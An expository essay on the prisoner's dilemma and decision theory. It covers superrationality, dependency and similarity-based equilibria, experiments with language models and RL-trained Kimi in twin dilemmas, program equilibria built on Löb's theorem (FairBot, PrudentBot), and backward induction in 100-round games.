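Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, identifies a stronger assumption that superrational players need, which Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass had defined earlier. The players must believe that both are rational and that both would still be rational if one of them chose differently. They must also stop treating the other player's move as fixed.

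Even so, this assumption does not exclude mutual defection. Halpern and Pass discard an option only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other option. With the standard payoffs, cooperating gets you between 0 and 2 and defecting gets you between 1 and 3. These ranges overlap, so neither option is discarded. A second test discards any outcome that gives a player less than they could guarantee themselves. You can guarantee yourself 1 by defecting, so the test removes the two outcomes in which one player gets 0, but leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Hofstadter gets cooperation by adding to his definition that superrational players pick the symmetric outcome with the highest payoff.

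The commenters also disagreed about what players normally know. King took the prisoner's dilemma to be a game of complete information, in which nothing is hidden, not even the other player's source code. The critic replied that complete information covers only the rules and the payoffs. Chess is a game of complete information, even though players don't have to explain their moves. A third commenter described an older justification of the Nash equilibrium in which players do know everything about each other's beliefs. Each player can then work out what the other will do. If each treats the other's move as fixed and chooses the best reply to it, both defect.

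Another critic, who teaches game theory at Smith College, proposed a variant in which both players submit a move, one of the two moves is picked at random, and the other is changed to match it. In that game your choice has a 50% chance of deciding both moves, so even a causal reasoner would cooperate. The critic thought that a definition of rationality that makes this game the same as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma would hide what the dilemma is supposed to teach.

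King's argument seems to work only for someone who already accepts EDT or LDT, and that person still has to judge how alike the two players are. A commenter on King's post warned against learning about FDT and then cooperating with anyone who claims to follow it. The commenter argued that if you can't tell whether the other player's choice depends on yours, you are close to being "a rock with 'cooperate' written on it", and a real FDT agent would defect against you. King agreed with the comment.

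### An opponent with opposed goals

Two rational players can also have no goals in common, as in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. To produce it, humanity has to work with an alien machine whose only goal is to have more paperclips in its own universe, and which can use the same substance to make them. Each side gets one chance to seize more of the substance, but doing so destroys some of it. They have never dealt with each other before and never will again.

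| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

These are the standard payoffs, with a billion lives as the unit for one player and a paperclip as the unit for the other. Yudkowsky wanted an example in which readers really prefer to defect against a cooperator. People find it hard to imagine being completely selfish towards a fellow prisoner, and may favour cooperation because they feel sorry for him. Nobody feels sorry for the machine, which feels no pain when it loses paperclips. Giving up a billion lives so that the machine can have two paperclips seems outrageous. But both players still do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

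The example also rules out Schwarz's suggestion of making the players care about each other. If humanity should cooperate, it has to be because the machine's choice depends on humanity's.

Commenters disagreed about whether it could. One argued that if both sides are good at getting what they want, they face the same problem with different units, so they will solve it the same way and should cooperate. Another replied that this assumes its conclusion. If humanity cooperates and the machine defects, the machine gets its best outcome, so it is hard to call the machine irrational. A third thought you should defect if you know of no causal or logical link between the choices, and cooperate if you know that both sides are instances of the same type of reasoner. That commenter saw no reason to expect every powerful optimizer to mirror your choice.

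The third commenter seems right. Different goals don't necessarily prevent logical dependence. A procedure could use only a table of payoffs and some facts about the other player, and ignore whether the payoffs are lives or paperclips. Two agents running that procedure would choose alike here. But a good paperclip maximizer doesn't have to work that way, and in Yudkowsky's story humanity has never seen the machine make a decision. With these payoffs, to justify cooperating, humanity would need to think it more likely than not that the machine's choice follows humanity's. Shared goals would have been some evidence of a shared origin, and perhaps of shared reasoning.

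Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, replaces the assumption of similarity with one about prediction. The players are rational and predict each other correctly, and this would still be true if either chose differently. Fourny then repeatedly deletes outcomes that give a player less than they could guarantee. In Yudkowsky's table, each side can guarantee 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes in which one side gets nothing. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 2, which rules out mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

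Fourny's method uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes, so it doesn't matter that one side counts lives and the other counts paperclips. It extends Hofstadter's superrationality to asymmetric games, although in some of them it eliminates every outcome. Fourny concedes that the assumptions are strong. He notes that it would be enough for the players to believe them, even wrongly, but humanity has little reason to believe them about a machine it has just met.

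### Equilibria with correlated choices

In 2003 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed the dependency equilibrium for players whose choices may depend on each other. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), he wanted to show that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. His equilibrium assigns a probability to each pair of moves, rather than to each player's moves separately as a Nash equilibrium does, so what a player expects of the other can change with their own move. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that each player then maximizes their expected payoff conditional on the move they make, as EDT recommends.

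With the standard payoffs, suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the other two outcomes has probability 1/8. If you cooperate, the other player cooperates with probability 3/4, so your expected payoff is 1.5. If you defect, they cooperate with probability 1/4, and your expected payoff is again 1.5. Since neither move is better, this is a dependency equilibrium. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) gives the general condition that all moves a player makes with positive probability must have the same conditional expected payoff. The players in the example match 75 percent of the time, which is the threshold at which EDT is indifferent.

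To check whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, we also need the expected payoff of defecting. If nobody ever defects, this payoff is undefined, because conditioning on defection means dividing by zero. Spohn avoids this by using a series of distributions that approach certain cooperation but give every outcome some probability. In one such series, both players defect together with a small probability, and each defects alone with a much smaller one. A player who defects can then be almost certain that the other has defected too, and expects about 1, while a player who cooperates expects about 2. As both probabilities shrink to zero, mutual cooperation becomes a dependency equilibrium.

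Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because it is the limit of distributions in which the players choose independently and defecting is therefore always better. *Elliptic curves in game theory* shows that every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two options each is a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition. Spohn therefore shows that cooperation is consistent with maximizing conditional expected payoff, but not that rational players will cooperate. To tell whether they will, you also need to know how much their choices depend on each other.

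*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies the idea to players of different types, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) relates it to equilibria between learning agents.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an equilibrium with a fixed degree of similarity, b. A player considering a switch in strategy assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep their current strategy. With the standard payoffs, switching from mutual cooperation to defection would yield 3 − 2b instead of 2, so cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2. Switching from mutual defection to cooperation would yield 2b instead of 1, so defection is stable if b is at most 1/2. With b fixed, both are therefore equilibria only at b = 1/2. At b = 0, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium,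 and at b = 1, players must choose the common strategy with the highest payoff.

### Acting on a measure of similarity

These calculations require the players to know how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies agents that receive a single number measuring how different they are. Two people each submit a policy to play one round on their behalf. Each policy sees the number, perhaps with some noise, and then cooperates or defects.

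In Oesterheld and colleagues' main example, each person submits a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If you lower yours to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Your policy then cooperates only if its random amount is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 percent of the time. The other policy cooperates if its random amount is at most 0.9, so it defects 10 percent of the time. With the standard payoffs, you gain 0.2 from your policy's defections and lose 0.2 from the other policy's, so you have no reason to lower your threshold. They also consider a version in which mutual cooperation pays 3 and defecting against a cooperator pays 4, where the same change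 would lose you 0.1 overall.

A follower of CDT, like one of EDT or LDT, can submit a threshold of 1 if they expect the other person to submit 1, because lowering it would cause the other policy to receive a different number. Similarity can therefore support cooperation between causal reasoners if they choose their policies beforehand and the policies receive honest information about each other. In sealed rooms with no such information, similarity gives them no causal reason to cooperate.

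In another equilibrium, both people submit thresholds of 0 or less and their policies always defect. When Oesterheld and colleagues let randomly initialized policies take turns learning the best reply to each other, the policies usually ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies and to play the best reply against random policies.

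Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, using a score from 0 to 100 percent. They collected ten answers from each model at each score. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the similarity score was 80 percent, and it never cooperated at the highest scores.

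In their written reasoning, the models often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most of these answers assumed that the other player would otherwise defect (q, with r at zero), while a few assumed that it would make the opposite choice (p). The two readings lead to different thresholds, so a player needs to know which one a score of 70 percent refers to. Some models weren't very sensitive to the score's meaning. Three cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and in a later test Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. The results show that mentioning similarity can make many models cooperate, but not that the models judge similarity well.

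### Training against copies

A player's habits also depend on what produced them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on one-shot dilemmas against its own copies. In one of the 32 scenarios they wrote, Kimi and a copy with identical instructions each run a market stall and must decide whether to keep the usual price or slash it. None of the scenarios used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

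For each scenario, the researchers sampled a group of 16 answers. They graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and then made answers more or less likely according to how far they were above or below the group's average. Suppose half of the group cooperates, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1:

- A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and scores (7 × 1 + 8 × −1)/15 = −1/15.
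- A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, and scores (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 = 16/15.
- The group's average is 1/2.

The training therefore makes defection more likely. In any mixed group of 16 with these payoffs, a defector scores 17/15 more than a cooperator. As defection spreads, the average score falls, from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects. The training favors defection because it compares answers given by the same version of Kimi, and changing one answer leaves the other 15 as they are. The grading thus treats the other players' moves as fixed, as CDT does. Comparing each score with the average doesn't cause the problem, since defectors would have the higher raw scores without it.

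The researchers trained Kimi for 70 steps, until its answers stopped changing much. They mainly wanted to know whether its stated views would change too. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, the trained model named CDT 3.4 times as often as it had before training. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the change extended beyond that game.

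Kimi's new views were not very consistent. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. One commenter doubted that such questions reveal a single underlying preference, since a model can give different answers to different audiences.

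The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They simplified the environment and designed it to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that mirror the twin dilemma so directly, and that the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker in more general training with several agents. Further training might also easily override it. They don't have a good estimate of the effect's size in practice. Rewarding all copies for the group's total would instead favour cooperation, because with these payoffs each extra cooperator adds 1 to the total.

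The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which decision theory is correct. A commenter who usually prefers FDT thought that FDT should recommend defecting in this set-up. If so, Kimi might have moved towards CDT only because people associate CDT with defection.

Natural selection favoured FDT in an earlier simulation, reported in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020). The simulation began with 10,000 agents, split equally among unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors (representing CDT) and FDT agents. Topper repeatedly paired them at random for one-shot dilemmas with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, and let the more successful agents reproduce. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90 percent of the time.

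Defectors ignore the signal because their choice cannot change it. FDT agents cooperate only if the signal identifies the other player as an FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT agents later dominated the population. When the signal was right 60 percent of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than defectors. They began to do better at about 65 percent.

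The two studies differ in whether players can direct their cooperation towards others like themselves. In Kimi's training, no player can tell a cooperator from a defector, so cooperators help defectors as much as they help each other. In a group with 15 cooperators and one defector, the defector scores 2 and each cooperator scores 13/15. Topper's FDT agents can usually detect a lone defector among them. It averages 4.3, while the FDT agents average 6.7 against each other.

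FDT agents still need to meet one another often enough. When Topper started with a large majority of defectors, FDT took over only if random mutations kept adding new FDT agents. Without mutations, defectors continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

Topper's result also depends on the signal being hard to fake. The simulation had no agents that looked like FDT agents but always defected, and such agents would have done very well. The winners also don't need to understand logical dependence. An agent that followed the rule "cooperate with anyone who seems to be my type" would do just as well if others could recognize it equally reliably. A causal reasoner who could choose its type in advance might choose that rule too, if enough others already followed it.

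## One round between programs that can read each other's code

In Topper's simulation, agents recognized each other by a signal that was sometimes wrong and that a clever defector might have faked. Now suppose the players are computer programs, and each receives the other's complete source code before it moves. Neither program needs to estimate how similar the other is, because the code determines what the other will do. Binmore, who rejects the argument from twins, suggested such an exchange in the 1980s, though he still thought cooperation irrational.

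Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe the game with two people, Alice and Bob, who each submit a program to play one round for them. Each program takes the other's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and Alice and Bob get the resulting payoffs. Choosing a program is therefore itself a game. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of that game, which is a pair of programs where neither person would gain by submitting a different one.

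### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It can contain a description of its own code because of Kleene's recursion theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on.

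If Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot, they get 2 each. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Both submitting CliqueBot is therefore a program equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game.

CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that differs by even one character. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that if you added a comment to one copy, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, the other copy would defect. McAfee and Howard independently came up with the idea for CliqueBot in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so their programs would have defected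 against each other. You could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but its author would have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with.

It would be better for a program to judge its opponent by what it does than by how its code is written. The program could run its opponent's code to see how it would play, but if the opponent does the same, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

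### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot avoids this loop by searching for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can express claims about programs because you can encode any program as a number. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is hard to see because each cooperates only after proving that the other does, so you might expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question without hints got it wrong at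 first, himself included.

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that if a certain sentence has a proof, then the sentence is true. Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove the sentence itself.

This is surprising because the "if" statement looks harmless. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture. Most people would agree that if Peano arithmetic proves the hypothesis, then it is true. But if Peano arithmetic could prove that "if" statement, it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. In general, Peano arithmetic can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences it can also prove outright.

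The "if" statement comes from FairBot's code. Suppose different people wrote the two FairBots, so the argument can't rely on the programs being identical. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so if A has a proof, B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true. Peano arithmetic can prove both of these facts from the code.
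2. So if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this too, since it follows from the earlier steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

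This also works if the programs are written in different languages, and even if they use somewhat different axioms. They don't need to recognize each other as FairBots.

The argument leads to cooperation only because FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other program cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two such programs defect against each other, by the same argument with the moves swapped.

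Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot plays its mirror image. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect, so it gets 3 and its mirror image gets 0.

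### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues don't count this in FairBot's favor, because we don't feel obliged to repay everything that happens to benefit us. Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, which would spread the virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. You could describe this as a prisoner's dilemma against a virus that always cooperates, but you wouldn't infect your friends in return.

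PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

PrudentBot needs slightly stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic for the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom. FairBot then passes the second test, as does another PrudentBot, and in both cases the rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots.

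PrudentBot needs the test against DefectBot in order to defect against CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this type considers only how its opponent plays against it, and it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Against either opponent, it can prove that the opponent cooperates, but it can't tell whether that cooperation depends on its own.

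The table shows what happens when Alice and Bob choose from these four programs, with Alice's payoff first.

| Alice's program | Bob: CooperateBot | Bob: DefectBot | Bob: FairBot | Bob: PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

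If these are the only options, Alice does at least as well with PrudentBot as with any other program, whatever Bob submits, and sometimes better. So a dominance argument, which supports defection in the original game, now supports submitting a program that often cooperates.

PrudentBot loses this advantage if Bob can also submit TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. Alice would then get 2 with CooperateBot but at most 1 with PrudentBot. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program, so no program is best against all opponents. Barasz and colleagues think a TrollBot is unlikely in practice, but they have no precise definition of "best" that would justify ignoring it.

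### Does this support LDT or commitment?

Arbital presents programs like these as a working version of LDT, in which different selfish agents cooperate because they know each other's code. Critch concludes that CDT is an inadequate framework for such programs. A program benefits from cooperating because its opponent has predicted its move from its code. As in Newcomb's problem, the opponent makes this prediction before the program outputs its move.

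But Alice doesn't need to follow LDT to submit FairBot. Bob's program reads whatever she submits, so her choice causally affects its move. Suppose she thinks Bob will submit FairBot with probability x and DefectBot otherwise.

- Submit FairBot: 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x
- Submit DefectBot: x + (1 − x) = 1

Under CDT, EDT and LDT, she should submit FairBot if there is any chance that Bob will too. Because the theories agree, Conitzer and Oesterheld analyze the choice of programs with ordinary Nash equilibria. They add that this "sidesteps" the question of how the program itself should reason, since only the people who submit the programs have to be rational.

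The theories disagree if the program has to choose for itself. Suppose Alice submits a program that applies CDT when it runs. It treats the output of Bob's program as fixed, calculates that defecting gives Alice 1 more, and defects. Bob's FairBot finds no proof that Alice's program cooperates, so it defects too, and Alice gets 1. A program that applied LDT would take into account that FairBot's move depends on what the LDT program outputs. If it reached "cooperate" in a way that FairBot could prove, Alice would get 2. So if Alice follows CDT, she should not submit a program that applies CDT. Supporters of LDT would count this against CDT, as they do when CDT recommends breaking a resolution that it favoured making.

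A causal theorist can accept all of this and say that Alice benefits from making a commitment that Bob's program can read. This is MacAskill's distinction between a good act and a good character, except that here the character has a causal benefit even in a single round.

The results fit this explanation better than they support LDT as a theory of rational choice. FairBot doesn't apply LDT, since its code contains no payoffs and never compares options. It even cooperates with CooperateBot, although LDT would recommend defecting against a program that always cooperates.

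Duclaux and colleagues also prove that cooperation depends on players being unable to change their programs unnoticed. Suppose you could swap any program you submit for one that looks the same to your opponent but makes whichever move you like. Then, if nobody picks programs at random, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

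This theorem does not refute LDT, because the equilibrium test holds the other person's submission fixed, and LDT does not hold it fixed for exact copies.

FairBot helps LDT's supporters in a narrower way. Two FairBots cooperate even when they aren't copies of each other, and their cooperation doesn't depend on the measure of similarity or the theory of logical suppositions that LDT still lacks. Hofstadter's hope that different reasoners could work out that they should cooperate is therefore at least consistent. Barasz and colleagues don't claim much more. They ask whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas and answer "no, not yet", because real agents rarely have perfectly reliable access to each other's code and the proofs could take impossibly long to find.

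### Searches that have to stop

FairBot as described could search for ever, because there are infinitely many possible proofs, so a real program needs a limit. Critch's version considers only proofs of fewer than k symbols and defects if none of them works. Two such programs defect against each other if k is too small. But Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that they cooperate once k is large enough. The two programs can have different limits and different authors, provided that each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and allows longer proofs when the other's code is longer.

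Duclaux and colleagues confirmed the result for two FairBots with the same limit using Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of their roughly 159,000 lines of code for the proof system, but Lean checks that work, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the models. The proof shows that a large enough k exists but not how large it is, so it gives no guarantee for any particular program.

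PrudentBot is harder to adapt because its second test requires a proof that another program's search fails. Proving that no proof of up to k symbols exists may take more than k symbols. When proof length is unlimited, PrudentBot can get around a similar difficulty by adding an axiom, but the bounded version has to search through longer proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues show that if PrudentBot uses the same large limit for both tests, it cooperates with itself and with FairBot only if sufficiently short proofs of failure exist. Otherwise, both programs in each pairing defect. Finding such proofs would settle the open question in logic of whether a formal system can prove in about n symbols that it contains no contradiction of up to n symbols. So the 2s that PrudentBot gets against FairBot and itself in the table hold for unlimited searches, but nobody knows whether they hold for this limited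 version. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to carry over "with the right parameters", which might mean giving the second test a larger limit than the first.

### Running the other program

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, however long the search. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) therefore returns to the idea of running the other program. Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to stop the endless loop in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 1 percent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

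When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step, so it contains 99 simulations on average. The last program cooperates without simulating its opponent, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and Alice and Bob get 2 each. If Alice submits DefectBot instead, Bob's program defects except in the 1 percent of cases where it cooperates immediately. She then averages 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, so she does better by not switching. The chain resembles a repeated game that has a 1 percent chance of ending after each round and in which each player copies the other's last move.

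However, other programs can now exploit Bob's program. Against DefectBot, it averages 0.99 instead of 1. It also shares FairBot's weakness of cooperating with CooperateBot.

With three players, a program that simulated both of the others would set off simulations that multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number of steps, then give the programs it simulates random numbers that put them on earlier steps. If all the programs can see the same random numbers, this method can produce almost every equilibrium outcome that programs like CliqueBot can. Without shared random numbers, it can't produce some of those outcomes in some games. This limitation doesn't apply to the standard prisoner's dilemma, because each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves.

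Researchers have also begun to use language models to play these games or to read the programs' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests them in a prisoner's dilemma played between programs, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters, which infer what an opponent's code does instead of proving it. Inference is more practical than proof for complicated programs, but a model can misread the code, so its user loses the protection against exploitation that a proof provides.

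### Other equilibria

Readable code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice and Bob both submit DefectBot, neither can gain by switching, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

There are many other equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as nobody gets less than they could secure against hostile opponents. In the standard dilemma, each player can secure 1. Suppose Alice's program cooperates half the time and Bob's always cooperates, but each defects if the other's code differs from what they agreed. Alice averages 2.5 and Bob averages 1. The arrangement is unfair to Bob but stable, because if he submits any other program, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1.

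Evolution might favour some equilibria over others. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight types of program, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Programs that earned more than average became more common. Starting from random mixtures, every population ended in full cooperation, sometimes with FairBot as the only survivor. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 percent of populations ended in full cooperation. These results assume that the short proofs of failure discussed above don't exist. If they do, the share for the original eight programs falls from 100 to 95.9 percent. The outcome also depends on which programs the researchers include, so it is weak evidence of what people would submit if they could write any program.

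Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much the programs could learn about each other. Each program received a probability for each of the eight types its opponent could be, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperated if the total probability of the types it would normally cooperate with was high enough. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's type that this information removed.

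When programs required a total probability of 80 percent and the information came from the programs' behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 percent, the transparency threshold for cooperation fell to 0.14, or to 0.07 if the information came from structural similarities in their code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Lower requirements make cooperation possible with less information, but they also allow a program to cooperate with a defector it has misidentified.

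## One hundred rounds with a known last round

Players who cannot read each other's code can still learn about each other by playing more than once. In 2008 Yudkowsky followed his story about the paperclip machine with a version in which humanity and the machine play 100 rounds. Each side sees the other's move after every round, and both know from the start which round is the last. The payoffs follow the same pattern as before, except that a unit is worth a million lives to humanity instead of a billion.

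If both sides cooperate in every round, each gets 2 × 100 = 200, which for humanity means 200 million lives. If both defect in every round, each gets 100. Yet on the standard analysis, two rational players will defect in all 100 rounds. Yudkowsky asked his readers whether they really believed this was rational.

### Working back from round 100

No round follows round 100, so nobody can reward or punish a move made in it. Round 100 is therefore a one-shot dilemma. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so both players defect.

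Your move in round 99 can't change what happens in round 100, because both players will defect then regardless and get 1 each. Adding that 1 to every payoff in the table changes 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 3, 2 and 1. Defecting still earns 1 more, so both players defect in round 99 too. In round 98 you add 2 to every payoff, and so on back to round 1, where you add 99. Adding the same number to every payoff never changes which move is better, so both players defect in all 100 rounds.

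Arbital calls this the standard CDT analysis, but it does not follow from CDT alone. Under CDT you count every effect of your move, including how the other player treats you later. Suppose you know the other player will play tit for tat for all 100 rounds. If you cooperate until round k and defect from then on, you get 2 in each of the first k − 1 rounds, 3 in round k and 1 in each round after that, for a total of 101 + k. Defecting from the start earns 102, and waiting until round 100 earns 201. A causal reasoner who is sure of facing tit for tat will therefore cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last.

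Looking ahead becomes a problem when both players do it. Suppose you both plan to cooperate before round m and defect from round m on, or to start defecting earlier if the other player does. You each get m + 99 points. If only you start one round earlier than planned, you gain 1 point and get m + 100. If you both do, you each lose 1 point and get m + 98. After 99 such steps by both players, you each get 100 points instead of 199.

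### What the players have to know

Backward induction requires the players to have common knowledge that there are 100 rounds. If you know which round is the last but suspect that the other player doesn't, you can't assume they will defect in it. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the length is enough to allow cooperation in a Nash equilibrium. If every round might be followed by another, there is no known last round from which to start the induction.

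The payoffs must be common knowledge too. If you think the other player might take some pleasure in cooperating to the end, round 100 may not be a prisoner's dilemma for them, and you can't be sure they will defect.

The argument also requires the players to know a lot about each other's rationality. In round 100, you only need to be rational yourself. For the argument to justify defecting in round 99, you must also know that the other player is rational, because otherwise your move might affect what they do in round 100. In round 98, you must also know that they know you are rational, because otherwise they might cooperate in round 99 in the hope that you will cooperate in round 100. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, so round 1 requires 99 layers. Common knowledge of rationality includes all of them.

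Even this is not quite enough, because the argument covers every position the players might reach, including those that rational players would never reach. Suppose both have somehow cooperated for 98 rounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, backward induction still requires you to expect the other player to defect in round 99. For the argument to work, the 98 times this prediction has already failed must give you no reason to doubt it.

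### The dispute over surprising moves

Critics began to attack this last premise in the late 1980s. According to *Backward induction in games* (2000), some called the assumptions behind backward induction incoherent as well as implausible.

The philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Brian Skyrms developed the charge of incoherence, which is roughly as follows. Suppose you cooperate in round 1. A rational player would not have done so, so the other player has a reason to doubt that you are rational. If they decide that you are probably playing tit for tat, their best response is to cooperate until near the end, and you will both finish with almost 200. You can work this out before the game begins. The assumptions therefore seem to imply both that you should always defect and that you would do better if you didn't. Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988) connects such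 paradoxes with the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economists Robert Sugden and Philip Reny made related objections. Players may start with a shared belief in each other's rationality, but they may give it up after a move that contradicts it.

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the best-known defence of backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play follows the backward-induction path. In such a game, players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't strictly qualify, because both players move at once in each round. Much of the debate is therefore about a simpler game, Robert Rosenthal's centipede, in which players take turns.

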